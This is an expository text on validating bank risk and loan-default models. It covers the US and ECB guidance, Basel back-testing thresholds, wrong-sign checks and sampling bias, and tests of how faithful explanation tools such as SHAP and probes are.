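The new guidance covers the loan model, because the model estimates a probability from an applicant's records. It does not cover generative AI, such as a language model that writes an assessment of each applicant, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as new and fast-changing, and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The main US guidance on validating bank models therefore does not cover verbalisers or written reasoning,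 whose explanations are especially hard to check.

The change that matters most for explanations is in how the agencies treat a model's theory. In 2011, they expected documented evidence for a model's "overall theoretical construction". In 2026, they said that reviewing the theory may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. This makes sense because a neural network that learned from loan records may have no theory of default to review.

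But the change allows banks to use an explanation tool where they used to rely on theory. The Federal Reserve text does not define interpretability measures or require banks to show that these measures describe the model faithfully. A validator could run SHAP, find that debt relative to income ranks highest, and record this as evidence of conceptual soundness. A stricter validator could insist on testing SHAP first, because the agencies still want critical analysis of the quality of the evidence. The text supports such testing but does not require it.

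### Reviewing the loan model step by step

Under the 2011 guidance, a validator reviewing conceptual soundness begins with the model's purpose and design. If the developers built the loan model to predict default within a year, for example, she should object to using it for ten-year mortgages without further work. The developers should have documented the design well enough for her to see its limitations.

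She then checks whether the data represent the lender's customers and market. The records may come only from boom years, or from a region where the lender no longer operates. They also show repayment only for people who received loans, so they provide little information about the kinds of applicant the lender has always refused. This check depends more on facts about the records than on her beliefs about borrowers.

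The validator next tests the developers' assumptions. Suppose the developers treated a blank savings field as zero savings. The validator can fill the blanks in another way, retrain the model and see how many decisions change. If hardly any do, the assumption is harmless even if it was wrong.

Developers must justify each input they choose. Under the FDIC version, judgement in design should be "consistent with published research and with sound industry practice", which makes prior expectations an official part of the review. Published research draws on other lenders' loans, so it can correct a bank's own credit officers. But if the developers took their list of inputs from the same research, the model was bound to be consistent with it. Such a standard also counts against new findings, such as the link between stroma and breast cancer survival.

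The agencies also wanted validators to compare the model with alternative theories, which can make the review much more demanding. For example, people might default because their debts were unaffordable from the start, or because they lose their income and heavy debt leaves them less able to cope. Both theories predict that debt relative to income will matter overall, so confirming this doesn't show which is right. But if the first theory is right, the ratio should predict default even among borrowers whose earnings never fell. The validator can check the loan records for that pattern, and the result could contradict her expectations.

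The validator next runs sensitivity tests, in which she changes an input slightly and checks that the output stays within an "expected range". For an applicant with a predicted risk of 8 per cent, she might raise debt relative to income from 30 to 32 per cent and expect the predicted risk to rise by no more than one percentage point. If it rises to 15 per cent, the model may be unstable. She should also change several inputs together, since they may interact in unforeseen ways, and try extreme values to find where the model breaks down.

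These tests have an advantage over reading an explanation because the validator runs the model itself and doesn't depend on SHAP to describe it. But the validator can make any model pass if she chooses the expected range after seeing the results. Having credit officers choose the range beforehand prevents this, but a model may then fail even though it is correct. For example, risk may really jump at a certain level of debt because other lenders stop offering credit there. The guidance lets the bank respond to a bad result by changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or trying a new approach. The validator needs to find out why the result was unexpected before she can choose sensibly among these responses.

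Finally, she can compare the model with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model or data from a credit bureau. The 2011 guidance places benchmarking under ongoing monitoring but says that developers can use it too. A difference between the model and the benchmark does not show which of them is wrong. A close match is evidence in the model's favour, but the FDIC version warns that it could give the bank "a false degree of comfort". For example, a vendor's model may have been trained on the same credit bureau records and may repeat the same errors.

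Credit officers are also a benchmark, so their agreement with a model calls for the same caution. The 2026 guidance omits the warning, although it gives benchmarking a bigger role by naming it as an alternative to reviewing theory.

### Checking the direction of each effect

Validators commonly check that each input raises or lowers the predicted risk as expected. In a simple model such as logistic regression, each input has a coefficient, which is positive if the input raises the predicted risk and negative if it lowers it. Economists say a coefficient has the "wrong sign" if its sign is the opposite of what they expected. In a more complex model, the same input may raise the risk for some applicants and lower it for others, so the validator can change the input for many applicants and count how often the predicted risk moves as expected.

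Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collected 40 examples of how wrong signs arise in economics. Several of the causes could easily affect the loan model:

| Input | Expected effect on risk | Possible cause of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Debt relative to income** | Raises it | The lender accepted people with heavy debts only if they were reliable in ways the data do not record |
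| **Missed payments** | Raises it | The model leaves out loan size, and people with missed payments received smaller loans |
| **Time in the job** | Lowers it | Nearly all borrowers had been in their jobs for about the same time, so the estimate is very imprecise |
| **Savings** | Lowers it | The data use low numbers for high savings |

In some of Kennedy's examples, the coefficient's sign is correct and the researcher has misread it. A model of house prices that includes total floor area may give a family room a negative coefficient, because with the total held constant, a family room means smaller bedrooms or no dining room. Likewise, in a loan model that includes total card debt, having more credit cards might lower the predicted risk, because a person who owes the same amount on more cards may have more unused credit. A credit officer who associates many cards with trouble could reject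 a faithful explanation of a sound model.

Kennedy considers a wrong sign a blessing, because it alerts researchers that something needs investigation. The fault may lie in the theory, the data, the method or the reader's interpretation. Researchers can also treat the check as a formal test. If a sign is wrong by more than chance would allow, that counts against the model's specification, meaning its choice of inputs and the form of the equation. Kennedy adds that it is hard to say how often this test would detect a bad specification, since a specification can be bad in so many ways.

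### Searching for the right signs

The check loses its value if developers keep changing the specification until the signs come out right. Kennedy explains that such a search almost guarantees a model fitted to the peculiarities of one dataset. The usual statistical tests are then no longer valid, because the data used to choose a specification cannot also provide an unbiased test of it.

Small changes in a variable's definition can reverse the sign of its estimated effect. Krämer and Runde, whose work Kennedy describes, studied the theory that bad weather depresses traders and makes share prices fall. When they defined bad weather as complete cloud cover with humidity above 70 per cent, prices seemed to rise in bad weather. When they defined it as cloud cover above 80 per cent or humidity outside the range from 25 to 75 per cent, prices seemed to fall. A lender's developers can similarly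 define a missed payment as one that is 30, 60 or 90 days late, and count those from the past year or the past five years. If they try all six definitions and keep one that raises the predicted risk, the validator learns little from its sign.

Even without a search, the expected sign is weak evidence that an input matters, because an input unrelated to default will have that sign about half the time. The expected sign is therefore at most about twice as likely for an input that truly raises risk as for an irrelevant one, a likelihood ratio of 2.

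Suppose the developers start with 20 inputs, ten of them irrelevant, and delete every input with the wrong sign. About five of the irrelevant inputs will survive. The validator then sees a model in which every sign is right, but this was certain whatever the inputs were, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Requiring each effect to be statistically significant would remove most of the irrelevant inputs if the developers had made no other choices, but it would offer much less protection after a long search through definitions and combinations of inputs.

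Kennedy does not want researchers to ignore surprising data, because experimenting with data can uncover patterns that lead to a better theory. But it often also produces a specification that fits by accident. The remedies include reporting results from a range of specifications, forecasting data from outside the sample, and looking for other evidence that could disprove the new explanation. For example, if a developer concludes that debt has the wrong sign because the lender chose its indebted borrowers carefully, the old loan files should show more checks on those borrowers.

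When nobody can explain a wrong sign, Kennedy advises trying to publish it. Card and Krueger did so in 1994 after finding that a rise in the minimum wage was associated with higher employment, contrary to standard theory. A bank would not normally publish a puzzling result from its loan model, but its developers could report it to the validator without changing the specification. They could also list every specification they tried, so that the validator could tell whether they had searched for one that produced the right signs.

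### "Plausible and intuitive" estimates in Europe

Banks in the European Union can get permission to use their own models to work out how much capital they need to absorb losses. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", which makes agreement with expectations an explicit legal requirement. In June 2024, these internal models produced about 60 per cent of the credit risk total on which the largest banks' capital requirements depend, according to the European Central Bank, which supervises those banks (ECB, 2025).

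Supervisors have some reason to want a bank's model to make sense. The bank may need less capital if the model gives lower estimates of risk, so it has an incentive to accept a low estimate even if nobody can make sense of it. Requiring sensible reasons for the estimate gives the supervisor grounds to object before any losses appear.

The drawback that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention, that unintuitive results can be better estimates, comes from *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision* (2024), a report by the Dutch central bank (DNB) and markets regulator (AFM). The two supervisors conclude that the rules may need to be clarified or changed before banks can use some types of AI for this purpose. They also found that Dutch financial institutions weigh a model's performance against how easily they can explain it, and are more likely to choose a simple model for riskier activities,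 even when a more advanced one gives better results. A preference for familiar reasons may therefore reduce accuracy most in the activities where mistakes do the most harm.

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025 and kept it in the current edition, published in June 2026 (ECB, 2026). Under this section, banks should avoid needless complexity and show that a complicated model performs well enough to justify its complexity. They must also ensure that the model and its inputs have an economic rationale, and should consult experts from the business about which inputs to use. For the loan model, these experts would be the credit officers.

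If the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use explanation tools "to support the plausibility and intuitiveness of their estimates". The tools should show how much each input contributes to the predictions overall and to each individual prediction, which SHAP can do. This wording can lead to circular reasoning, because a bank that needs support for the plausibility of its estimates has a motive to choose a tool that provides it, and the experts who judge the result may also have advised on the inputs.

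The ECB guide includes safeguards that the 2026 US guidance lacks. Explanations should be robust and accurate, and banks must document the weaknesses of their explanation tools. Validators should examine at least once a year whether the tools are adequate and appropriate. The ECB also wants banks to use the tools to find cases where a model is not working and to learn why its estimates differ from actual results, which gives banks a reason to welcome an explanation that looks odd. But the guide lets each bank decide how to show that an explanation is accurate, and a bank that asked its credit officers would again be checking explanations against prior expectations.

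### Known weaknesses of explanation tools

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of AI explanations that supervisors should know about. An explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its decision, change drastically after a small change in the input, or not hold for a wider population than the one it came from. A misleading explanation can still look plausible. There is also no universally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete.

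A validator can check for some of these problems without asking anyone what they expected. To test for instability, she can change an applicant's income by a trivial amount and see whether the list of reasons changes while the predicted risk stays the same. To test whether an explanation generalises, she can compare the reasons for refusals across regions or years. But passing these tests does not show that an explanation is faithful, since a tool that always named the ratio of debt to income would pass both.

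Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that, under the rules, the demand for explanations is strongest for the models that the tools explain least well. Supervisors expect banks to review risky models more intensively, and a model that is hard to explain is likely to receive a high risk rating.

One proposal would allow some complex models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanations if they clearly perform much better than simpler ones. In return, banks would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a bank used such a model to calculate its capital, a stricter lower limit might also apply to the model's results.

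This proposal would reduce the pressure to produce a reassuring explanation, because a bank could admit that it had no good one. But good performance cannot make up for every gap in understanding. The pneumonia model predicted deaths well but was unsafe for guiding treatment. A lender could face a similar problem if it used the loan model to withdraw help from borrowers who were low-risk only because its staff were helping them.

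### Independence and shared training

Regulators rely on "effective challenge" to keep reviews from becoming a formality. This means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The corresponding conditions in the FDIC version are competence, incentives and influence. A bank can show influence by pointing to models it changed after validation.

Independence is mainly meant to keep validators' incentives from biasing the review. Validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. According to the 2011 guidance, review by the model's users is not enough, because they tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay and are less likely to object to errors that benefit them. The ECB guide describes three ways to separate validators from developers, ranging from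 separate units under different senior managers to separate staff within one unit. It expects large and complex banks to choose the first. The US agencies now put less weight on organizational structure and say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is.

None of these arrangements ensures that the validator's beliefs differ from the developers'. Requiring validators to be competent may even make their beliefs more alike. A validator needs modelling skills and a good knowledge of the business, so she has probably studied the same textbooks as the developers, read the same research and worked through the same years of low defaults. She can be honest, report to a different manager and still expect the same signs as the developers did.

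Adding more reviewers helps surprisingly little in this situation. Suppose that a bank asks several people how much a rise in debt should increase the risk of default, and averages their answers to set the expected range. If their errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as accurate as one from a smaller number of independent people:

equivalent number of independent reviewers = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

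If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five reviewers provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and 50 provide only about as much as 1.6. Replacing one of the five with someone whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help more than adding 45 people with the same training. For a loan model, that person might be someone from the team that collects overdue debts or someone who worked at a lender that failed.

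Both versions of the agencies' guidance tell banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, because one error could affect them all at once. The same reasoning applies to validators, so a bank could record where they trained and which downturns they have worked through, as it records which models share data.

Effective challenge still removes some of the circularity. An independent validator has no reason to hide an effect with the wrong sign, and she can demand the list of rejected specifications, set the expected range before the tests and require a rival theory. The model can then fail even if she shares the developers' beliefs. But these steps cannot reveal an error in those beliefs when both theories, the published research and the benchmark all contain it.

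The 2011 guidance does provide for checks on the experts. It says banks should record why credit officers override a model's decision and track how the overrides turn out. If the officers approve 100 applicants whom the model would have refused, the bank can later count how many repaid. It can't check repayment for applicants whom the model would have approved but the officers refused, because they received no loan. Both the FDIC version and the Federal Reserve text of 2026 say that when a model relies on expert judgement, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgement. For example, a bank can use loan records to check credit officers' expectation that heavy debt leads to default.

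## How banks test models against outcomes

In a plausibility review, experts assess the model. Once a lender has records of who repaid, it can use outcomes analysis to test both the model and the experts' judgments.

Suppose the loan model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 6 per cent risk of default within a year. If the model is right and the borrowers default independently of one another, about 60 will default, and the number will fall between 45 and 75 about 96 per cent of the time. The validator writes this range down before the year begins. If 90 borrowers default, she has good evidence that the model understates risk, even if its explanations look sensible.

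She can also calculate how often the test will be wrong. It will fail a correct model about 4 per cent of the time, and it will pass a model whose borrowers really have a 9 per cent risk about 5 per cent of the time. With only 100 borrowers, the range would be about 2 to 11, and the same faulty model would pass about 80 per cent of the time.

The FDIC version of the 2011 guidance refers to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", and the Federal Reserve's 2026 text refers to thresholds that the bank has established. As with sensitivity tests, the comparison would prove nothing if the validator chose the range after seeing the 90 defaults.

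A back-test must cover the full forecast period, so a model that predicts default within a year needs a full year of new results. Developers often set aside some records from the years they are modelling and test the model on those, but under the 2011 guidance this does not replace a back-test. If all the records come from a boom, testing on the ones set aside can't show how the model would perform in a downturn.

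The 2011 guidance also asks for several kinds of test, because a model can pass one and fail another. The loan model might rank borrowers perfectly from safest to riskiest while estimating each borrower's risk at half its true level. Comparing the number of predicted defaults with the number of actual defaults would reveal this error, which a ranking test would miss.

When developers revise a model, the bank should run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both sets of forecasts with actual outcomes. The same comparison is a convenient way to test experts' advice. Suppose the credit officers persuade the developers to add three percentage points to the predicted risk of every self-employed applicant. The bank can record the forecasts with and without the addition and check a year later which were closer to the outcomes. If the original forecasts were just as close, the officers'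 advice didn't improve them.

A bank can't wait 20 years for the final result of a mortgage before testing its model. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures that start soon after the bank begins using a model, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. The bank still needs the longer back-test, because a borrower who pays for three months may still default in the third year.

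### A back-test with known error rates

Banks' trading businesses provide the clearest example of a test with preset thresholds. Value-at-risk is an estimate of the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. If a bank's value-at-risk is €10 million, it should lose more than €10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires banks that use their own models for trading risk to count these exceedances. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank counts them once using its actual profits and losses and again using those it would have made if it had held the previous day's positions unchanged, then takes the larger count as its result. A day for which the bank cannot produce the figures also counts as an exceedance, so missing data cannot improve the result.

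If the true chance of an exceedance is p each day, and days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceedances in 250 days is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the results for a correct model and for several faulty ones. The current rules, as they stood in August 2026, sort banks into three zones:

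| Exceedances in 250 days | Probability if the true rate is 1% (correct) | Probability if the true rate is 2% | Probability if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green: 0 to 4** | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| **Amber: 5 to 9** | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| **Red: 10 or more** | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model has five or more exceedances about 11 per cent of the time, and a model whose true rate is 3 per cent has four or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold for rejection means rejecting fewer correct models but accepting more faulty ones. If supervisors rejected every model with even one exceedance, they would reject 92 per cent of correct models. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would accept the model with the 3 per cent rate 37.5 per cent of the time.

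The Committee created the amber zone because no single threshold keeps both errors low. A result in this zone could come from a good model or a bad one. The supervisor asks the bank for more information and raises its capital requirement by an amount that grows with the number of exceedances. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the requirement or may forbid the bank to use the model.

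These figures give a likelihood ratio. A green result is about seven times as probable from a correct model as from one with a true rate of 3 per cent. If those were the only two possibilities, a validator who started with a 0.6 probability that the model was correct would raise it to 0.91. If the alternative were instead a true rate of 2 per cent, the ratio would be only about 2, and she would raise it to 0.75. She therefore knows how weak the test is at detecting small errors.

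A plausibility review of the loan model has no such table. When the validator approves the model because debt relative to income comes first in its explanations, she doesn't know how often she would approve a faulty model or reject a sound one using that criterion.

### Checking whether a risk model's factors account for its results

A back-test can show that a risk model gives the wrong answer without showing why. The Basel rules add a test of the model's contents, called the profit-and-loss attribution test.

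A bank usually values its trades with detailed pricing systems and measures their risk with a simpler model that includes fewer "risk factors" (causes of gains and losses). Suppose a trading desk holds Italian and German government bonds, but its risk model includes only German interest rates. If Italian rates jump and German rates do not, the pricing system shows a large loss and the risk model shows almost none.

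For each of the past 250 trading days, the bank uses the pricing system to calculate how much the desk's positions from the previous evening changed in value. It then calculates the change again using only the risk model and its factors. The bank compares the two sets of results using two statistics.

The Spearman correlation checks whether the two methods agree about which days were better and worse. The bank ranks the 250 days by each method, from the largest loss to the largest gain, and calculates the correlation between the ranks. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the overall spread of gains and losses:

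KS = largest gap, at any value x, between the share of days at or below x under one method and the share under the other

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spearman correlation** | Above 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.80 | Below 0.70 |
| **KS statistic** | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.12 | Above 0.12 |

A desk is green if both statistics are in the green range and red if either is in the red range. Any other desk is amber and is subject to a capital surcharge. A red desk must use the regulators' standard formula until it returns to green and has met the back-testing requirement for the past 12 months.

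The statistics detect different faults. If a risk model always showed half of the true change, it would rank the days perfectly and have a correlation of 1, but its gains and losses would be too tightly bunched. With normally distributed changes, its KS statistic would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. A model that produced the right spread of gains and losses on the wrong days could have a perfect KS statistic of zero but a correlation close to zero.

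In a limited but useful sense, this tests an explanation. A list of risk factors amounts to a claim about what makes the desk gain or lose money, and the claim fails if actual movements in those factors do not reproduce the changes in value. The result does not depend on whether anyone finds the factors plausible. The rules also keep the pricing system's data as the standard of comparison. A bank may, with documentation, adjust the risk model's market data to match the pricing system's, for example when the two take prices at different times of day, but not the reverse.

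However, the pricing system is itself a model, so the test shows whether the simpler model agrees with the more detailed one, and both could misprice the same bond. The test therefore resembles a check of faithfulness. Desks also have to pass the back-test, which uses actual losses to check whether the model is accurate.

The test also cannot identify a unique explanation. If French and German interest rates moved together all year, a risk model that used German rates for a desk full of French bonds could pass, and would go wrong only when the two rates diverged. To find out which rate mattered, someone would have to change one and hold the other constant. The test's thresholds are also less well understood than the back-test's. The Basel text gives a p-value for each KS threshold (0.264 for 0.09 and 0.055 for 0.12) but no error rates for the correlation or for the two statistics together.

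### How approved value-at-risk models performed

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) compares the daily forecasts of six large American banks with their trading results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks used the models behind these forecasts to manage risk and to set their regulatory capital. Large portfolios could contain tens of thousands of positions and depend on several thousand market factors.

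Each bank should have had about six exceedances. One bank had six, three had three each, one had one and one had none, so most of the models overstated ordinary risk. But 14 of the 16 exceedances fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The losses could also be far larger than forecast. At one bank, they exceeded value-at-risk by an average of almost six standard deviations of its daily results.

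The regulatory test penalised banks for too many exceedances but never for too few, which Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest may have encouraged banks to overstate their risk. Five of the six banks had too few exceedances in the whole period to fail the test, even though some of their forecasts were far from the losses they were supposed to describe.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a much simpler model for each bank. It forecast the next day's risk only from the size of recent gains and losses, without data on the bank's positions or the markets it traded in. Its value-at-risk was lower on average than that of the banks' models, its exceedances came to about 1 per cent of days, and its worst misses were comparable to theirs. It also adjusted faster when markets became turbulent. The formal back-tests could barely distinguish the two approaches. Under each, one bank's model failed the test of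 the overall exceedance rate.

A reviewer who judged the models by their reasoning would surely have preferred the banks' versions, which represented the actual trades. That detail did not improve the forecasts, but it was useful in other ways. For example, a manager could not use the simple model to decide which position to sell.

### How approved default models performed

Models that estimate default did worse in a German study. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use internal models to set their capital, and a lower estimated probability of default means less capital. Supervisors first had to examine and approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

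*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares estimated and actual default rates for corporate loans from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 banks that adopted this system. The banks moved their loans into the system in stages, so each bank had some loans whose estimates affected its capital and others whose estimates did not yet. For loans under the new system, the average estimate was below the actual default rate in all five years. For the other loans, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. An earlier version of the study put the shortfall for loans under the new system at 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

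The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks at once, with one loan under each system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower. The banks also charged higher interest on average on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew those loans were risky. On a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

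Behn and colleagues think the most natural interpretation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, though they accept that others are possible and do not allege fraud. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, so banks did not simply cut their estimates when a loan moved to the new system. The new incentives may also have changed which loans the banks made and how well the models worked on them.

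The approved models were better than the others at separating companies that would default from those that would not, but the overall level of their default estimates was wrong. This is why the guidance asks for tests of both ranking and level. The study also shows that having outcome data is not enough. The rules required banks to validate the models every year and adjust them if estimates did not match defaults, but the gap between the two remained in 2012.

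### When there are too few outcomes

Outcomes analysis also has limits, and each one forces the validator to return to the model's design and assumptions. The simplest is that some events happen too rarely to provide enough outcomes to test the model against.

Suppose a lender has made 300 loans of a new type and none has defaulted. The default rate could still be about 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce no defaults in 300 loans about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple version of this calculation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication:

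highest rate consistent with no events in n trials ≈ 3 ÷ n

The "highest rate" here is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, and the rule works for more than about 30 trials. The lender would need about 3,000 loans without a default to show that the default rate is below 0.1 per cent. It would need more if the loans were likely to default together, since 300 loans to employees of one factory are closer to a single trial.

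Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that prior knowledge matters most in this situation. They point out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. For the 300 loans, treating every default rate as equally likely beforehand gives an estimate of 0.33 per cent, while another common neutral assumption gives 0.17 per cent. A lender that set its interest rates using the first estimate would expect about twice as many defaults as one that used the second.

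If the validator has good reason to think the new loans resemble an older type with a default rate of 2 per cent, she can include that knowledge, perhaps giving it the same weight as 100 loans. The estimate is then 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5 per cent. Winkler and colleagues prefer using such knowledge openly to choosing a deliberately cautious figure, which can backfire in later calculations. But the estimate now depends heavily on whether the two types of loan are alike, which she can judge only by reviewing the product, the borrowers and the model's assumptions.

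### When the lender sees only some outcomes

A lender sees repayment only from people it approved, so a back-test may be a poor guide to how a new model will perform on all applicants.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measures sampling bias using loans that the consumer lender Monedo had approved at random, so the borrowers represented all applicants. When the researchers estimated the models' AUC from ordinary approved loans instead, they missed the true value by about 0.12. In a simulation, the same method put the default rate among applicants a model accepted at about 1.4 per cent, when the true rate was about 21 per cent.

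Their remedy is to give each refused applicant a provisional outcome, drawn at random according to a prior estimate of that person's risk, and to average the results over many draws. This cut the error in the AUC to about 0.01. The prior estimate can come from the lender's current model, and in simulations even a poor estimate was better than ignoring refused applicants. The method was less accurate when staff had overruled the model for reasons the data did not record.

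A validator needs to know how the lender made its past decisions, which she can learn only from its policies and files. If officers refused people with court judgments against them but nobody recorded the judgments, approved applicants will be safer than they appear in the data. Approving a few applicants at random is the most direct check on her assumptions, although the lender has to accept some losses.

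### When conditions change

A model can also pass for years and then fail when market conditions change. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) followed five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had losses above their value-at-risk forecasts on a share of days not significantly different from the correct 1 per cent. Almost all of these exceedances came after June 2007. The banks' earlier forecasts were about twice as high as they needed to be, so losses rarely exceeded them. During the crisis, losses exceeded the forecasts on 2.7 to 4 per cent of days at three banks, and on about 5 and 10 per cent at the other two.

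The models relied on an average of about three years of past market data. When the crisis began, most of that data still came from calm markets, so the forecasts took months to catch up. A reviewer who knew the length of the data window could have found this weakness before the crisis by working out how slowly the forecasts would rise if losses suddenly doubled, and then running that case through the model.

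The 2011 guidance warns that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, when the data do not reflect harsher conditions. Conceptual review is the only way to examine conditions that have not happened yet. But reviewers still have to think of the right condition to test, and a whole profession can misjudge one, as mortgage analysts did when they considered a large fall in house prices unlikely.

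### When a model is right for the wrong reasons

The banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study came close to 1 per cent overall because years of excessive caution offset a period of severe underestimation. Errors can cancel out between groups as well as over time. Suppose half of the 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 6 per cent are self-employed and have a true risk of 9 per cent, while the rest have a true risk of 3 per cent. About 60 will default, as the model predicts, and the model will pass. If the lender then expands until 80 per cent of its borrowers are self-employed, the default rate will rise to 7.8 per cent.

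If the validator counted defaults separately for the two groups, she would find about 45 in one and 15 in the other, not the 30 in each that the model predicts. But she could divide borrowers in thousands of ways, and if she tried them all, the model would look wrong on some by chance. Her knowledge of lending helps her choose a few to test. A prior expectation is useful here even if it is mistaken, because the count can contradict it.

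No way of splitting the records would have exposed the danger in the pneumonia model, because its predictions for asthma patients were correct. To find it, someone had to ask why asthma appeared to protect patients.

### Why the two reviews need separate scores

Each review catches errors that the other misses, so averaging their scores can hide what a bank should do about a model. Suppose a bank marks each review out of ten. A model with 9 for conceptual soundness and 3 for outcomes averages 6, and so does a model with 3 and 9. The first might resemble the German default models, which had supervisors' approval but needed higher estimates. The second might resemble the pneumonia model, which needed repair before hospitals could use it. A third model, with 6 for both, has the same average but might need neither remedy.

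A combined score would also mix a test with known error rates and a judgement whose error rate nobody has measured. If the loan model fails its back-test, the validator knows how often a correct model would fail it. But letting a convincing explanation make up for the failure would mean she no longer knows how often her procedure approves bad models.

The 2011 guidance allows outcomes analysis to include expert judgement "to check the intuition behind the outcomes", which leaves some room for explaining away a poor result. An expert who sees 90 defaults where the model predicted 60 may offer a reason, such as a factory closure, that may be correct. The Basel back-test shows how to use such explanations without discarding the result. Banks must document an explanation for every exceedance, but the exceedance normally still counts. A bank may exclude one only if it shows that the loss came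 from a risk factor with too little market data to model, if it already holds more capital against that factor than it lost, and if the supervisor does not object.

Separate scores also prevent double counting. In the example of the 300 loans, the validator based her estimate of 0.5 per cent partly on her belief that the loans resembled an older product. If she reported that estimate as an outcome and then gave the model more credit for agreeing with what she knew about the older product, she would count the same knowledge twice. She should report that none of the 300 loans defaulted and that the default rate could be as high as 1 per cent, then explain separately why she expects it to be lower.

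Sometimes a bank should record that it has too few outcomes to test a model. The 2011 guidance says that a bank in this position should tell senior managers and the model's users, and compensate with other controls. For example, the lender could cap the number of new loans until more results arrive. A high mark for conceptual soundness may justify starting with a small number of loans, but it cannot replace the missing outcomes.

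## Tests of explanations that do not rely on expert agreement

A validator can test an explanation against outcomes, just as a bank tests a lending model against repayment records. Because an explanation describes the model, the relevant outcomes are the model's own responses. The validator can observe how the model responds to new inputs. She can also use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's input or internal state, to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. These responses are easier to collect than repayment records because the model gives a prediction for anyone, including people the lender refused.

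*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a general framework on this idea. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and judges it by how well it answers questions about the model:

error of an explanation = average gap, over the chosen questions, between the answer the explanation implies and what the model does

One question might be what risk the model would give the refused applicant if she had an average payment record. The model gave her a 24 per cent risk, and SHAP attributed 5 points of it to a missed payment. Someone who subtracted those 5 points would expect 19 per cent. If the model gives 22 per cent, the explanation is wrong by 3 points on that question.

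A researcher has to choose the questions, the permitted forms of explanation and the way to measure error. Once these are fixed, the size of the error is a fact about the model and does not depend on what credit officers believe about borrowers.

### Null controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was common at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared to respond by chance.

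The salmon was a null control, a run of the same procedure on a case where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. In AI, the simplest equivalent is a copy of the model with random weights, which, as earlier studies of saliency maps and autoencoders found, can still yield sensible-looking explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher scores the explanation method on the real model and on B random copies, then calculates:

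p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1 ÷ 21, or just under 0.05, which is low enough to meet the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Researchers often take an accurate probe as a sign that the model has learned to represent the property.

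| Property | Real model compared with guessing | Real model compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether a film review is positive** | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| **Parts of speech** | Better | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| **Location of a named place** | Much better | Significantly better by the final layers |

Probes can succeed on random networks because much of the information is already in the input text. A review that contains "excellent" is probably positive, and a random network preserves enough of that word for a probe to detect it. Comparing probes on the trained model and a random network therefore shows how much the model adds to what was in the text. A small difference does not mean that the trained model lacks the information. Similarly, an auditor who finds "financial distress" in a language model's activations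 may have found only what the applicant wrote on the form.

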